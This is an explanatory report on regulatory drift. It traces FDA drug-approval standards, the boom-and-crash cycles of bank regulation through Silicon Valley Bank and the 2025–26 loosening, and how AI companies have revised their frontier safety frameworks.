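The FDA's leaders were meanwhile changing how the agency reviewed drugs in general. In 2025, they offered some companies vouchers for reviews that would take one or two months instead of about a year. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally ask for one good trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the usual two trials. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological medicines. The supporting evidence can be animal studies, results from a related disease or an explanation of how the drug works. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals* reports that the agency also revised its draft guidance on proof of effectiveness in the same direction.

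By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial and a 0.06% chance in two. If companies tested 1,000 drugs, half of which worked, and each trial detected a working drug 90% of the time, the FDA would approve 450 useful drugs and about 12 useless ones after one trial each. If it required two trials, it would approve almost no useless drugs but only 405 useful ones. But if only a tenth of the drugs worked, one in five of those approved after a single trial would be useless. A one-trial standard therefore depends heavily on supporting evidence that gives good reason to expect the drug to work.

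Prasad and Makary deny that they are relaxing standards (Beaney, 2026, *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*), and Congress has allowed approvals based on one trial since 1997. The announcement also partly reflected existing practice. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each new drug had fallen since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. Former senior officials were worried about how the leaders had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that the change had pushed out at least one high-ranking official.

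In the same month, the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to very rare genetic diseases. One model was the case of a baby known as K.J., for whom doctors designed a gene-editing therapy that nobody else could use. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*, calls the framework a new pathway, but AGG's *New Frontier* points out that the draft creates no new pathway and leaves the legal standards unchanged. The framework would let a company study closely related treatments together, which could produce evidence where no single treatment has enough patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway" and Other Initiatives* (2025) reports that, under an earlier outline, the approach would also be open to some common diseases without good treatments.

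Makary's successor may drop or extend these policies. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November 2026. A Congress controlled by Democrats will now probably decide who leads the agency, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026).

### Entry: exceptions that became precedents

The cohort studies can't show whether the standard for fast approval has changed, because they include only drugs that met it. The FDA also rarely explained its refusals publicly until July 2025, when it published more than 200 rejection letters. Individual decisions give better evidence of a change in the standard.

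The clearest example is a series of approvals for drugs to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Sarepta's drug Exondys 51 produced less than 1% and did not clearly improve walking, but the FDA approved it in 2016 after a sharp internal argument. The agency later approved other Sarepta drugs of the same type on similarly weak evidence. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that two of these had failed to improve boys' ability to climb stairs, but it still planned to seek regular approval for them.

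This looks like drift, because the agency went well below its own experts' threshold and then did much the same again before the first drug's confirmatory trial had produced results. The second part of the test, whether equally strong evidence would have tightened the standard, also suggests a problem. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA has no process for reconsidering a surrogate after confirmatory trials fail. A failed trial therefore won't necessarily make the agency less willing to accept the surrogate for the next drug, although a successful one can make it more willing.

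That verdict doesn't apply to the whole programme. The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns with three, Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena, according to IntuitionLabs' summary of the January 2025 report. The FDA has recently asked for better evidence for cancer drugs, and now prefers randomised trials to trials without a comparison group. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo dropped plans to seek accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug because the agency had indicated that their data wouldn't support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

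A company can also avoid the programme's obligations by getting regular approval on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals of this kind, for new uses of existing drugs. In 2025, the FDA's cancer centre approved 38 new uses for existing cancer drugs, and only one was an accelerated approval. Some surrogates are well enough established to justify this, such as cholesterol for heart disease. When a surrogate isn't, regular approval is the looser decision, and a count of accelerated approvals leaves it out.

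The one-trial policy is harder to judge. It formally loosens the rules by requiring fewer trials, but FDA leaders announced it openly, and it may do no harm if the supporting evidence is strong. Researchers could test that by checking how many drugs approved after one trial later fail a second.

### Deadlines that nobody enforced

The written rules on deadlines stayed strict for the first three decades. FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) notes that the original regulations already let the FDA withdraw a drug if its maker didn't pursue the confirmatory trial with due diligence. Yet in 2022, the inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials past their original completion dates. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on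 drugs whose trials were late.

Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, received accelerated approval in 2009. No confirmatory trial was underway then, and once doctors were using the drug routinely, few patients would join one. The company also hadn't settled on a dose to test in combination with other drugs, and Folotyn's ownership changed in 2019. The FDA has now agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

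These are good explanations for a delay, but they aren't evidence that patients could safely keep taking an unproven drug. Doubts about a drug should have made its trial more urgent, yet Tibau and colleagues found the longest waits among drugs with low benefit or serious warnings. Weak effects also take longer to measure, so leniency may not be the whole reason. The deadlines therefore failed the test for drift before 2022 because they were weakly enforced, although their text had not changed.

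The reform law tightened the written rules, but it is too early to know how strictly the FDA will enforce them. Drugs approved in 2023 won't reach five years after approval until 2028. Enforcement also needs staff, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency hasn't recovered from the mass departures of 2025.

Late studies aren't confined to this programme. When the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases in 2021, it required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the agency identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, a side effect the study was supposed to measure. Tavneos may be an unusually bad case. In a study that RAPS reported on in July 2026, companies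 had completed the required or promised follow-up work for nearly nine in ten drugs.

### After a failed trial

The FDA has clearly become stricter in responding to cancer drugs that fail. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. Some of the increase reflects the larger number of approvals, but the agency also began a systematic review of unconfirmed cancer drugs in 2021, before Congress gave it new powers. Companies usually agreed to withdraw a drug when the FDA asked. This counts against the premise that rules tighten only after visible harm, because the trials had shown that the drugs didn't help, not that they had caused a sudden wave of deaths.

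Withdrawal could still be slow. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on four uses of cancer drugs, for which withdrawal took between 1 and 47 months. Prescriptions for three of these uses fell after the bad news, so doctors or insurers were responding as well as the regulator.

The FDA has been more lenient with drugs for diseases other than cancer. The liver drug Ocaliva failed its confirmatory trial, and in 2024 the FDA refused to grant it full approval but let it stay on sale while it considered more data. The company withdrew the drug in 2025, at the FDA's request, after further safety concerns. The withdrawal was slow, but the FDA had at least recognised that the trial had failed.

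The approval of Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, another treatment for Duchenne, is harder to defend. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. In 2024, the FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for boys who could walk, citing improvements on secondary measures such as how quickly they could stand up. It also extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't walk. A trial has many secondary measures, so some often look good by chance, and the researchers hadn't designed this trial to draw conclusions from them. Good secondary results shouldn't justify approving a drug that failed its main test if bad ones wouldn't have prevented its approval had it passed.

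Following up on a drug is also difficult after its accelerated approval is converted to regular approval. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, told AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" once it grants regular approval. Liu told RAPS that companies then have little incentive to run a trial that might go badly.

After several patients on Elevidys died of liver failure, the FDA, under new leaders, demanded in 2025 that Sarepta stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency allowed shipments to resume for boys who could still walk. Sarepta also had a great deal of money at stake. Because families and manufacturers often ask for the same thing, it is impossible to tell from the record of approvals how much of the FDA's leniency came from commercial pressure and how much from patients who were willing to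 take the risk.

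## Bank regulation in booms and after crises

Like the parents who wanted Elevidys back, supporters of easy credit can say exactly what they stand to gain. There are far more of them, because easy credit lets families buy homes and firms expand straight away, while any crisis it leads to is usually years off. Several economists and lawyers think governments therefore loosen financial rules in booms and tighten them after crashes. Crashes are common enough to test this idea across countries and centuries.

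### Ten booms that ended in a crash

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examined ten of the most famous financial booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash of 2008. He started from Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten biggest bubbles. He left out the Dutch tulip mania as too small, France's Mississippi Bubble as too similar to the South Sea Bubble, and a government debt crisis. He then split the housing bubbles of the 2000s into separate American, Irish and Spanish cases, and added the English crash of 1825.

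Dagher counted a policy as following the cycle if it helped credit and asset prices grow during the boom or restricted credit during the bust. He looked at laws, enforcement and day-to-day supervision. Because strictness is hard to measure, he relied mainly on other scholars' accounts of each case. His definition doesn't depend on whether a change was wise, so loosening in this sense isn't necessarily drift.

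By this standard, Dagher writes in a summary for ProMarket, deregulation came before every crisis from 1825 onwards. It usually intensified in the five years before the crash. Afterwards, governments rewrote the rules and often set up new supervisors, and in almost every case the ruling party soon lost office.

Both English cases involve the Bubble Act, which required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's approval. Parliament passed it in June 1720, at the height of the boom, because the South Sea Company wanted to stop rivals from competing for investors' money. So the strictest rule of that episode came before the crash, at the request of the firm at its centre. Stigler's railways similarly wanted low weight limits for trucks. After the crash, Parliament kept the Act in force for a century. In early 1825, during another boom, some legislators called for stricter enforcement. The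 effort backfired because many members of Parliament had invested in the new companies, and Parliament repealed the Act that June. Panic followed within months, and by the end of 1826 close to 10% of English banks had failed.

In the late 1990s, Brooksley Born, who ran the US agency that oversees futures trading, warned that nobody was supervising the huge private market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Treasury and the central bank opposed her. The industry, worried by her interest, lobbied for protection, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of the market from the agency's rules.

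Some of the evidence fits this pattern less well. Sweden removed old restrictions on its banks before its crisis in the early 1990s, but Dagher found no weakening of supervision there. Spain's central bank made lenders set aside more money against future losses while house prices were still rising, which softened the crash but did not prevent it. In Ireland, spending on supervisory staff rose throughout the boom even though the government was openly promoting "light-touch" regulation, so budgets are evidently a poor guide to how strict supervisors are.

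A bigger problem is that Dagher looked only at booms that ended in a crisis, like researchers who study organisations only after accidents. If governments deregulate in most booms, most crashes will follow deregulation even if it didn't cause them. This is a serious possibility, because seven of Dagher's ten crises date from 1990 or later, when most rich countries had been deregulating their banks for years. To show that booms loosen rules, a researcher would also need to study booms that ended without a crisis, and check whether governments loosened rules less when there was no boom.

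### What happens after governments free lending

Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026), in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, avoid part of this problem by starting from changes in the rules instead of from crises. Using about 1,200 sources, they answered 21 yes-or-no questions about banking rules in 18 rich countries for each year from 1946 to 2020. Nine of the questions concern rules that directly restrict lending, such as ceilings on total credit, controls on loan interest rates and barriers to new banks. The others cover matters such as deposit rates and the movement of money across borders. They counted a restriction as removed only when its last binding part was removed. They found 386 changes, of which 279 loosened the rules and 107 tightened them.

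They then estimated how credit and output differed from what they would otherwise have been in each of the ten years after a change. The estimates allow for each country's recent growth, inflation, interest rates and borrowing. When a government removed one restriction on lending, credit to households and firms was about 3.5% higher after five years. Output per person was 0.74% higher after three years. This gain peaked around year four and had disappeared by year eight.

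The chance that a banking crisis had begun was 2.8 percentage points higher three years after a single restriction was removed, and 9.8 points higher after eight years. The average risk in the sample was 1.9% a year, or about 14% over eight years, so removing one restriction would raise the eight-year risk from roughly one in seven to almost one in four.

This pattern appeared only with rules that directly restrict lending, most clearly when governments removed limits on the amount or price of loans. Letting in new banks had a slower and more lasting effect on credit and output, while the other reforms had little effect on either. Much of the new lending went to property. Interest rates did not rise, which suggests that lending grew because banks were offering more loans. A surge in demand from borrowers would normally have pushed rates up.

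Unlike Dagher's study, this one includes loosening that ended well, so the higher risk of a crisis can't simply be a result of choosing only cases that ended in crisis. It also shows that most of the danger came from one type of reform, which makes "deregulation" too broad a category.

The study is less conclusive about cause. A government might deregulate its banks because it already expects strong growth, and the same optimism could lead people to borrow too much. To test this, Grimm and colleagues compared countries that had made ten major liberalisations with weighted averages of similar countries that had not. Ten years later, credit was about 32% higher in the liberalising countries, and they were about 29 percentage points more likely to have entered a crisis.

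They also looked for changes made for reasons unrelated to the economy. In June 1958, for example, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state could not require new pharmacies to prove that an area needed them. A month later, another court applied the same reasoning to bank branches. The researchers found 17 such changes, and credit grew after these too. Only eight concerned lending restrictions, though, and the researchers used them to study credit rather than crises. The evidence that loosening causes more lending is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes crises. Grimm and colleagues do point out, however, that the expectation of a crisis three to six years later is unlikely to be a government's reason for loosening bank rules.

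The study doesn't show why governments loosened the rules, so it tests only half of the supposed cycle. It also doesn't measure how much capital banks must hold, which has been the main dispute over bank regulation in the United States since 2008.

The loosening may still have been justified despite the higher risk of crisis. The researchers weighed the extra consumption in good years against the losses in a crisis and found that liberalisation was worthwhile unless people were very averse to risk. The break-even level of risk aversion was 7.2. Most estimates for individuals lie between 1 and 3, although economists often assume higher values in models of share prices.

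The effect may also depend on how strict the rules were initially. Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, found that crises were most likely in countries with a moderate level of regulation. They explain that banks that have just gained some freedom concentrate on a few risky investments, while banks with more freedom can spread their risks. Their data cover 138 countries, but they measure regulation with a think tank's index of financial freedom, which combines many kinds of rules into one number.

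### Three explanations

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that stability leads people to take more financial risk. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) divides borrowers by how they can repay. A landlord might earn £80,000 a year from a building and borrow at 6%. On a loan of £600,000, the interest is £36,000, which leaves plenty to pay off the debt (hedge finance). On £1.2 million, the interest is £72,000, so the landlord can pay that but little more, and needs a new loan when the old one falls due (speculative finance). On £1.4 million, the interest is £84,000, and the landlord can keep going only by borrowing more or selling the building at a profit (Ponzi finance). Minsky thought that a long run of good years moves borrowers from the safest position towards the most dangerous one, because those who borrowed more did well and lenders saw few defaults. As debts grow, a rule gives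 less protection even if nobody changes it.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, described a "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). After a crash, public anger is strong enough to overcome the organised firms that normally block reform. Once markets recover, voters lose interest and the firms regain their influence, so officials delay or weaken the rules needed to carry out the law. Coffee concluded that reformers should pass broad laws while they can.

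Erik Gerding, another legal scholar, argued in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2014) that bubbles weaken financial regulation, which in turn makes the bubbles grow. Rising prices make rules look unnecessary and make breaking them more profitable, so legislators repeal them and firms find ways around them. This brings more money into the market and pushes prices higher.

| | What changes | When protection falls | What would count against the theory |
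|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Borrowers and lenders take more risk under the same rules | In long stable periods | Debts that stay easy to repay through many good years |
| Coffee | Officials delay or weaken rules as the public loses interest | As the last crash recedes, with or without a boom | Strict enforcement decades after a crash |
| Gerding | Legislators repeal rules and firms evade them | In bubbles, and fastest near the peak | Bubbles in which laws and compliance hold up |

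None of the three theories easily explains the decades after the Second World War. Economies grew quickly and memories of the Depression faded, yet on average the rules in the 18 countries Grimm and colleagues studied barely loosened before 1970, and none of those countries had a banking crisis until 1974. Minsky's theory could explain the delay if borrowers started out so cautious that risk took a generation to build up. The delay is harder to explain with Coffee's theory, unless governments had their own reasons for keeping control of credit, such as making banks buy government debt.

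Dagher suggests a simpler possibility, that voters and politicians who believe a crisis has become less likely will want lighter rules even if nobody lobbies them. This fits American surveys, in which public confidence in banks peaked near the height of the last two big booms and collapsed after the 2008 crash.

### From Dodd-Frank to Silicon Valley Bank

In July 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the biggest overhaul of American financial law since the 1930s. It required regulators to write 390 rules. According to Dagher, they had completed 267 by the end of 2015 and had not yet proposed 83. The law set stricter standards for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets, including an annual stress test in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

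In 2015, when Silicon Valley Bank was approaching $50 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged the Senate to raise the threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, but let the Fed keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the bill would make banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion more likely to fail. As the Senate voted on the bill, Dagher wrote that regulation appeared to be loosening again. In 2019, the Fed loosened the rules for most banks in that range. It tested them every two years instead of every year, and exempted many from a rule requiring them to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

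Silicon Valley Bank's assets then tripled in two years, to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the Fed blamed the bank's managers for failing to control the bank's risks, and its own supervisors for missing some problems and being slow to make the bank fix others. It also blamed the looser approach after 2018. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short by February. The looser rules had also delayed the bank's first stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, though, because the Fed's scenarios at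 the time assumed interest rates would fall.

The review's strongest evidence of drift comes from supervisory staff, who said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising them, although no written policy required it. This fits the second part of the test for drift, because supervisors needed stronger evidence than before to tighten. By contrast, Congress debated the change in the size threshold openly and had an official warning about the risk, so that change was a political choice rather than a misreading of a quiet period.

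Michelle Bowman, then also on the Fed's board, objected that Barr's review was too hurried and narrow, and called for an independent one. Her objection was reasonable, because an agency reviewing its own failure has reason to blame a law it didn't write. But the Fed also criticised its own 2019 rules and staff, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for its findings.

### A tightening that never took effect

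In July 2023, the Fed and two other regulators proposed stricter rules on capital. Capital is the money shareholders have invested in a bank, plus the profits it has kept. A bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. The proposal would have raised the main capital requirement by about 16% across the affected banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

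Only part of the Basel III endgame proposal was the usual reaction to a crash. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes it as a first attempt to carry out an international agreement from 2017, so regulators would probably have proposed something like it anyway. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gave them a reason to extend the rules to banks with $100 billion in assets and to make those banks count more of the unrealised losses on their bonds.

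Banks fought the proposal with a public campaign that included television advertisements during American football games. In September 2024, Barr outlined a milder version, with a 9% increase for the largest banks. The regulators never adopted either version. Barr gave up the supervision post after Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, and Bowman replaced him.

Dagher's study may help explain why this reaction was so weak. In his cross-country data, governments tightened rules more after crises that cost taxpayers more. Regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and charged the cost to other banks, so few voters lost money or had much reason to stay angry.

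### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

Bowman's regulators moved faster. In June 2025, they proposed relaxing the leverage rule for the largest banks, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe those assets are. They adopted the change that November, and it took effect in April 2026. According to OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Certain Regulatory Capital Standards* (2025), the old rule discouraged banks from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. The change reduces the capital required of the banks' parent companies by less than 2% in total, and of their subsidiaries by more, according to Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*. The parent companies' own requirements generally prevent them from paying the capital freed at subsidiaries out to shareholders.

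Regulators also loosened the capital rule for small banks. Since July 2026, small banks that choose a simplified system have needed capital worth 8% of their assets instead of 9%, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). A bank with $90 million of capital can now have $1.125 billion of assets instead of $1 billion. A bank that falls below the minimum has a year to recover instead of six months. The new minimum is the lowest allowed by the 2018 law, which let regulators choose any figure from 8% to 10%.

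The biggest changes are still pending. In March 2026, regulators proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes and a revised surcharge for the largest ones. The proposals followed a significant backlash against the 2023 version, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). The most complex new calculations would now apply only to the biggest and most international banks, a group that would not have included Silicon Valley Bank. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly (EconoTimes).

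The Fed's board also voted 6–1 in September to change its stress tests (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year, and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging does not loosen the requirements by itself, because it slows decreases as well as increases. If a bank's projected losses rise from 3% to 5%, for example, its requirement will reflect 4% in the first year. The annual comments could matter more, since banks have more reason than anyone else to argue for milder scenarios.

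Most of this is declared deregulation by the test for drift. Bowman (2025), in *Supervision and Regulation*, told Congress that her priorities included the efficiency of the financial system as well as its safety. In the same month, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily (*Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules*, 2025). But the leverage change took only five months from proposal to final rule, while the stricter capital rules proposed after Silicon Valley Bank failed had still not taken effect three years later.

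### Were the post-crisis rules badly made?

Legislators write crisis laws quickly, with little evidence about how the new rules will work. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued that such laws should therefore have a set review date and expire unless Congress renews them. Coffee opposed this because the banks would still be paying attention at the review date, after the public had lost interest. Both may be right, since a rule can need correction when only its opponents still want to change it.

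There is good evidence that some of the rules needed correction. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on regulation after the 2008 crisis, suggested in 2014 that the $50 billion threshold was too low. So did Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after. (Frank was also a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.) Neither man's argument supports raising it as far as $250 billion.

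Fixed dollar thresholds also become stricter over time. As prices rise, more banks cross them without becoming riskier, and Bowman says that some have not changed in four decades. Fixed computing thresholds for AI have the opposite problem and become looser. The Fed now plans to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks want the Fed to link the thresholds that trigger stricter capital rules to economic growth. If that means growth in the economy's dollar value, the thresholds would normally rise faster than prices, which would loosen the rule rather than just keep it as strict as it was.

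The case for the leverage change is stronger. A rule that requires as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan gives banks a reason to prefer the loan, and its designers meant it only as a backstop. Bowman says banks have since bought more Treasury bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That shows the change had its intended effect, but not that the banks are as safe as before. Silicon Valley Bank failed because its bonds, which carried almost no risk of default, lost value when interest rates rose.

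An opening statement in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) gives the more general defence that, almost two decades after the crisis, regulators have learned that parts of the system "may warrant recalibration". That is a good reason to hold a review, but a fair review would also consider where the rules are too weak. The bank failures of 2023 were recent evidence of weakness, and the final capital rules will help show whether regulators took that evidence as seriously as the complaints about cost.

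### A cycle around two trends

The evidence shows both a cycle and long-term trends, but the trends run in opposite directions for different kinds of rule. For credit ceilings and interest-rate controls, the main trend has been a lasting loosening. All 18 countries in Grimm and colleagues' study have moved towards freer lending since the 1970s, and they had largely converged by the decade before the 2008 crisis. Governments did not respond to that crisis by bringing back the ceilings and controls of the 1950s.

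Capital requirements have mostly risen over the same period. An international agreement set a common minimum in 1988. After the 2008 crisis, another raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added 2.5% that banks need to pay dividends freely. Regulators also created a buffer that they can raise during booms. The American changes in force so far reverse only a small part of these increases.

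Within these trends, governments have often loosened financial rules in good times and tightened them after crashes. Britain went through the full cycle in little more than two years. It abolished its credit controls in September 1971, property lending soared, smaller banks began to fail, and by the end of 1973 it had brought some of the controls back. But the cycle has no regular length. The Bubble Act lasted 105 years, and America's separation of ordinary banking from investment banking lasted from 1933 to 1999, through several booms.

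In Marchionne and colleagues' model, the same process could produce either a cycle or a lasting loosening of the rules. When a system has been stable for a while, regulators become complacent and loosen the rules. If a crisis follows, they tighten them again, and the cycle repeats. If no crisis comes, they keep loosening them, and the industry then resists any return to stricter rules. Banks in the model eventually become safer because they can spread their risks more widely. An industry without that advantage could become more dangerous as its rules loosened in the same way.

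## How AI companies have revised their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangers it will test its models for and the safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Each company sets its own limits, keeps the records and reviews the rules itself. It can also revise the rules whenever it likes, whereas American bank regulators normally have to publish a proposed change and take comments before they adopt it.

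### From threshold to safeguard

Some of the disasters that frameworks cover could kill millions of people, so companies can't wait to learn from incidents and rely on tests instead. A company first sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Staff then test the company's models. They have to draw out a model's full ability, which is hard because a model that fails a task once may succeed with a better prompt or after a hundred tries.

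If a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They include filters that block dangerous conversations and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

Under such a policy, safeguards can get stronger because models improve, without an incident or a revision. This avoids the main problem with the ferry's log, which was that the board learned nothing in a quiet year. But a company can move the threshold as its models approach it.

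At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Other companies say less about who decides. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

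Since January 2026, California has required large developers that make a material change to their frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to assess their frameworks at least once a year and explain how and why they changed them. Companies can still loosen their rules under both. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which could encourage companies to promise less.

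### Counting the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of successive versions so far. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all but three of the known public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced 12 of their 19 revisions in full. Most of the other seven revisions were small changes by Anthropic, which had published marked-up copies showing every edit.

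Zhu defined a commitment as any statement of what the company must, will or may do. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change counted only if it altered something that matters in practice, such as which models a test covers, who carries it out or what happens after a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as weakening, as did making a commitment stronger in one way but weaker in another.

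| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Of just over 300 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened them. More than half of Anthropic's 103 came from version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that loosened commitments is still 67%.

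Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. Companies stated what had changed and in which direction for 36% of the changes, mentioned only the general subject for 34%, and gave no hint of the remaining 30%. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies failed to properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. They omitted both kinds entirely at similar rates (33% and 30%), so the difference arose mainly because they described weakened commitments more vaguely.

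The figures for direction are more reliable than those for disclosure. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the entries first, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 individually. When three new runs of the model produced some different results, Zhu reviewed 249 entries, and a further blind check led to more corrections. Together, these steps reduced the share of changes coded as having no mention at all from 53% to 30%, but the share coded as loosening only fell from 77% to 75%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their results closely matched Zhu's on direction, but agreement on disclosure was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

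Zhu acknowledges being the only human coder. The other coders were AI systems made by one of the companies in the study, and they followed Zhu's codebook. The study also has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 75% is high for new rules that the companies expected to correct.

### Why the count can mislead

The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If all of them counted as tightening, tightening changes would outnumber loosening ones by about 250 to 230. That would overstate the tightening, because an added commitment can merely state what the company may do. The result also depends on how finely a researcher divides the text, since a promise with three parts can count as one change or three.

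Changes also differ in importance. A company that strengthened nine reporting duties but dropped its promise to hold back a dangerous model could score 90% for tightening. Meta's 2026 revision shows how hard it can be to weigh changes. It has far more additions than weakenings, but one weakening concerns what Meta does with a high-risk model, where "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Although that looks like a serious retreat, the old version also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one forbids release unless there is strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu counted this as weakened under the rule for mixed changes, but a lawyer might call it a clearer statement of much the same policy.

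A promise about the future is easy for a company to make, but harder to keep as its models approach the threshold where it applies. Dropping the promise early may matter less than narrowing it just before it would apply, but each counts as one change in a tally of revisions.

A company's practice can also move in the opposite direction from its written policy. Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither step required a new version of the policy. But Anthropic also disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its biological-weapons filters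 over 11 months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Someone who studied only the policy's text would miss all three events. To judge the direction of each important change, we have to read it, starting with the two companies whose revisions drew criticism first.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field only partly explains the low scores.

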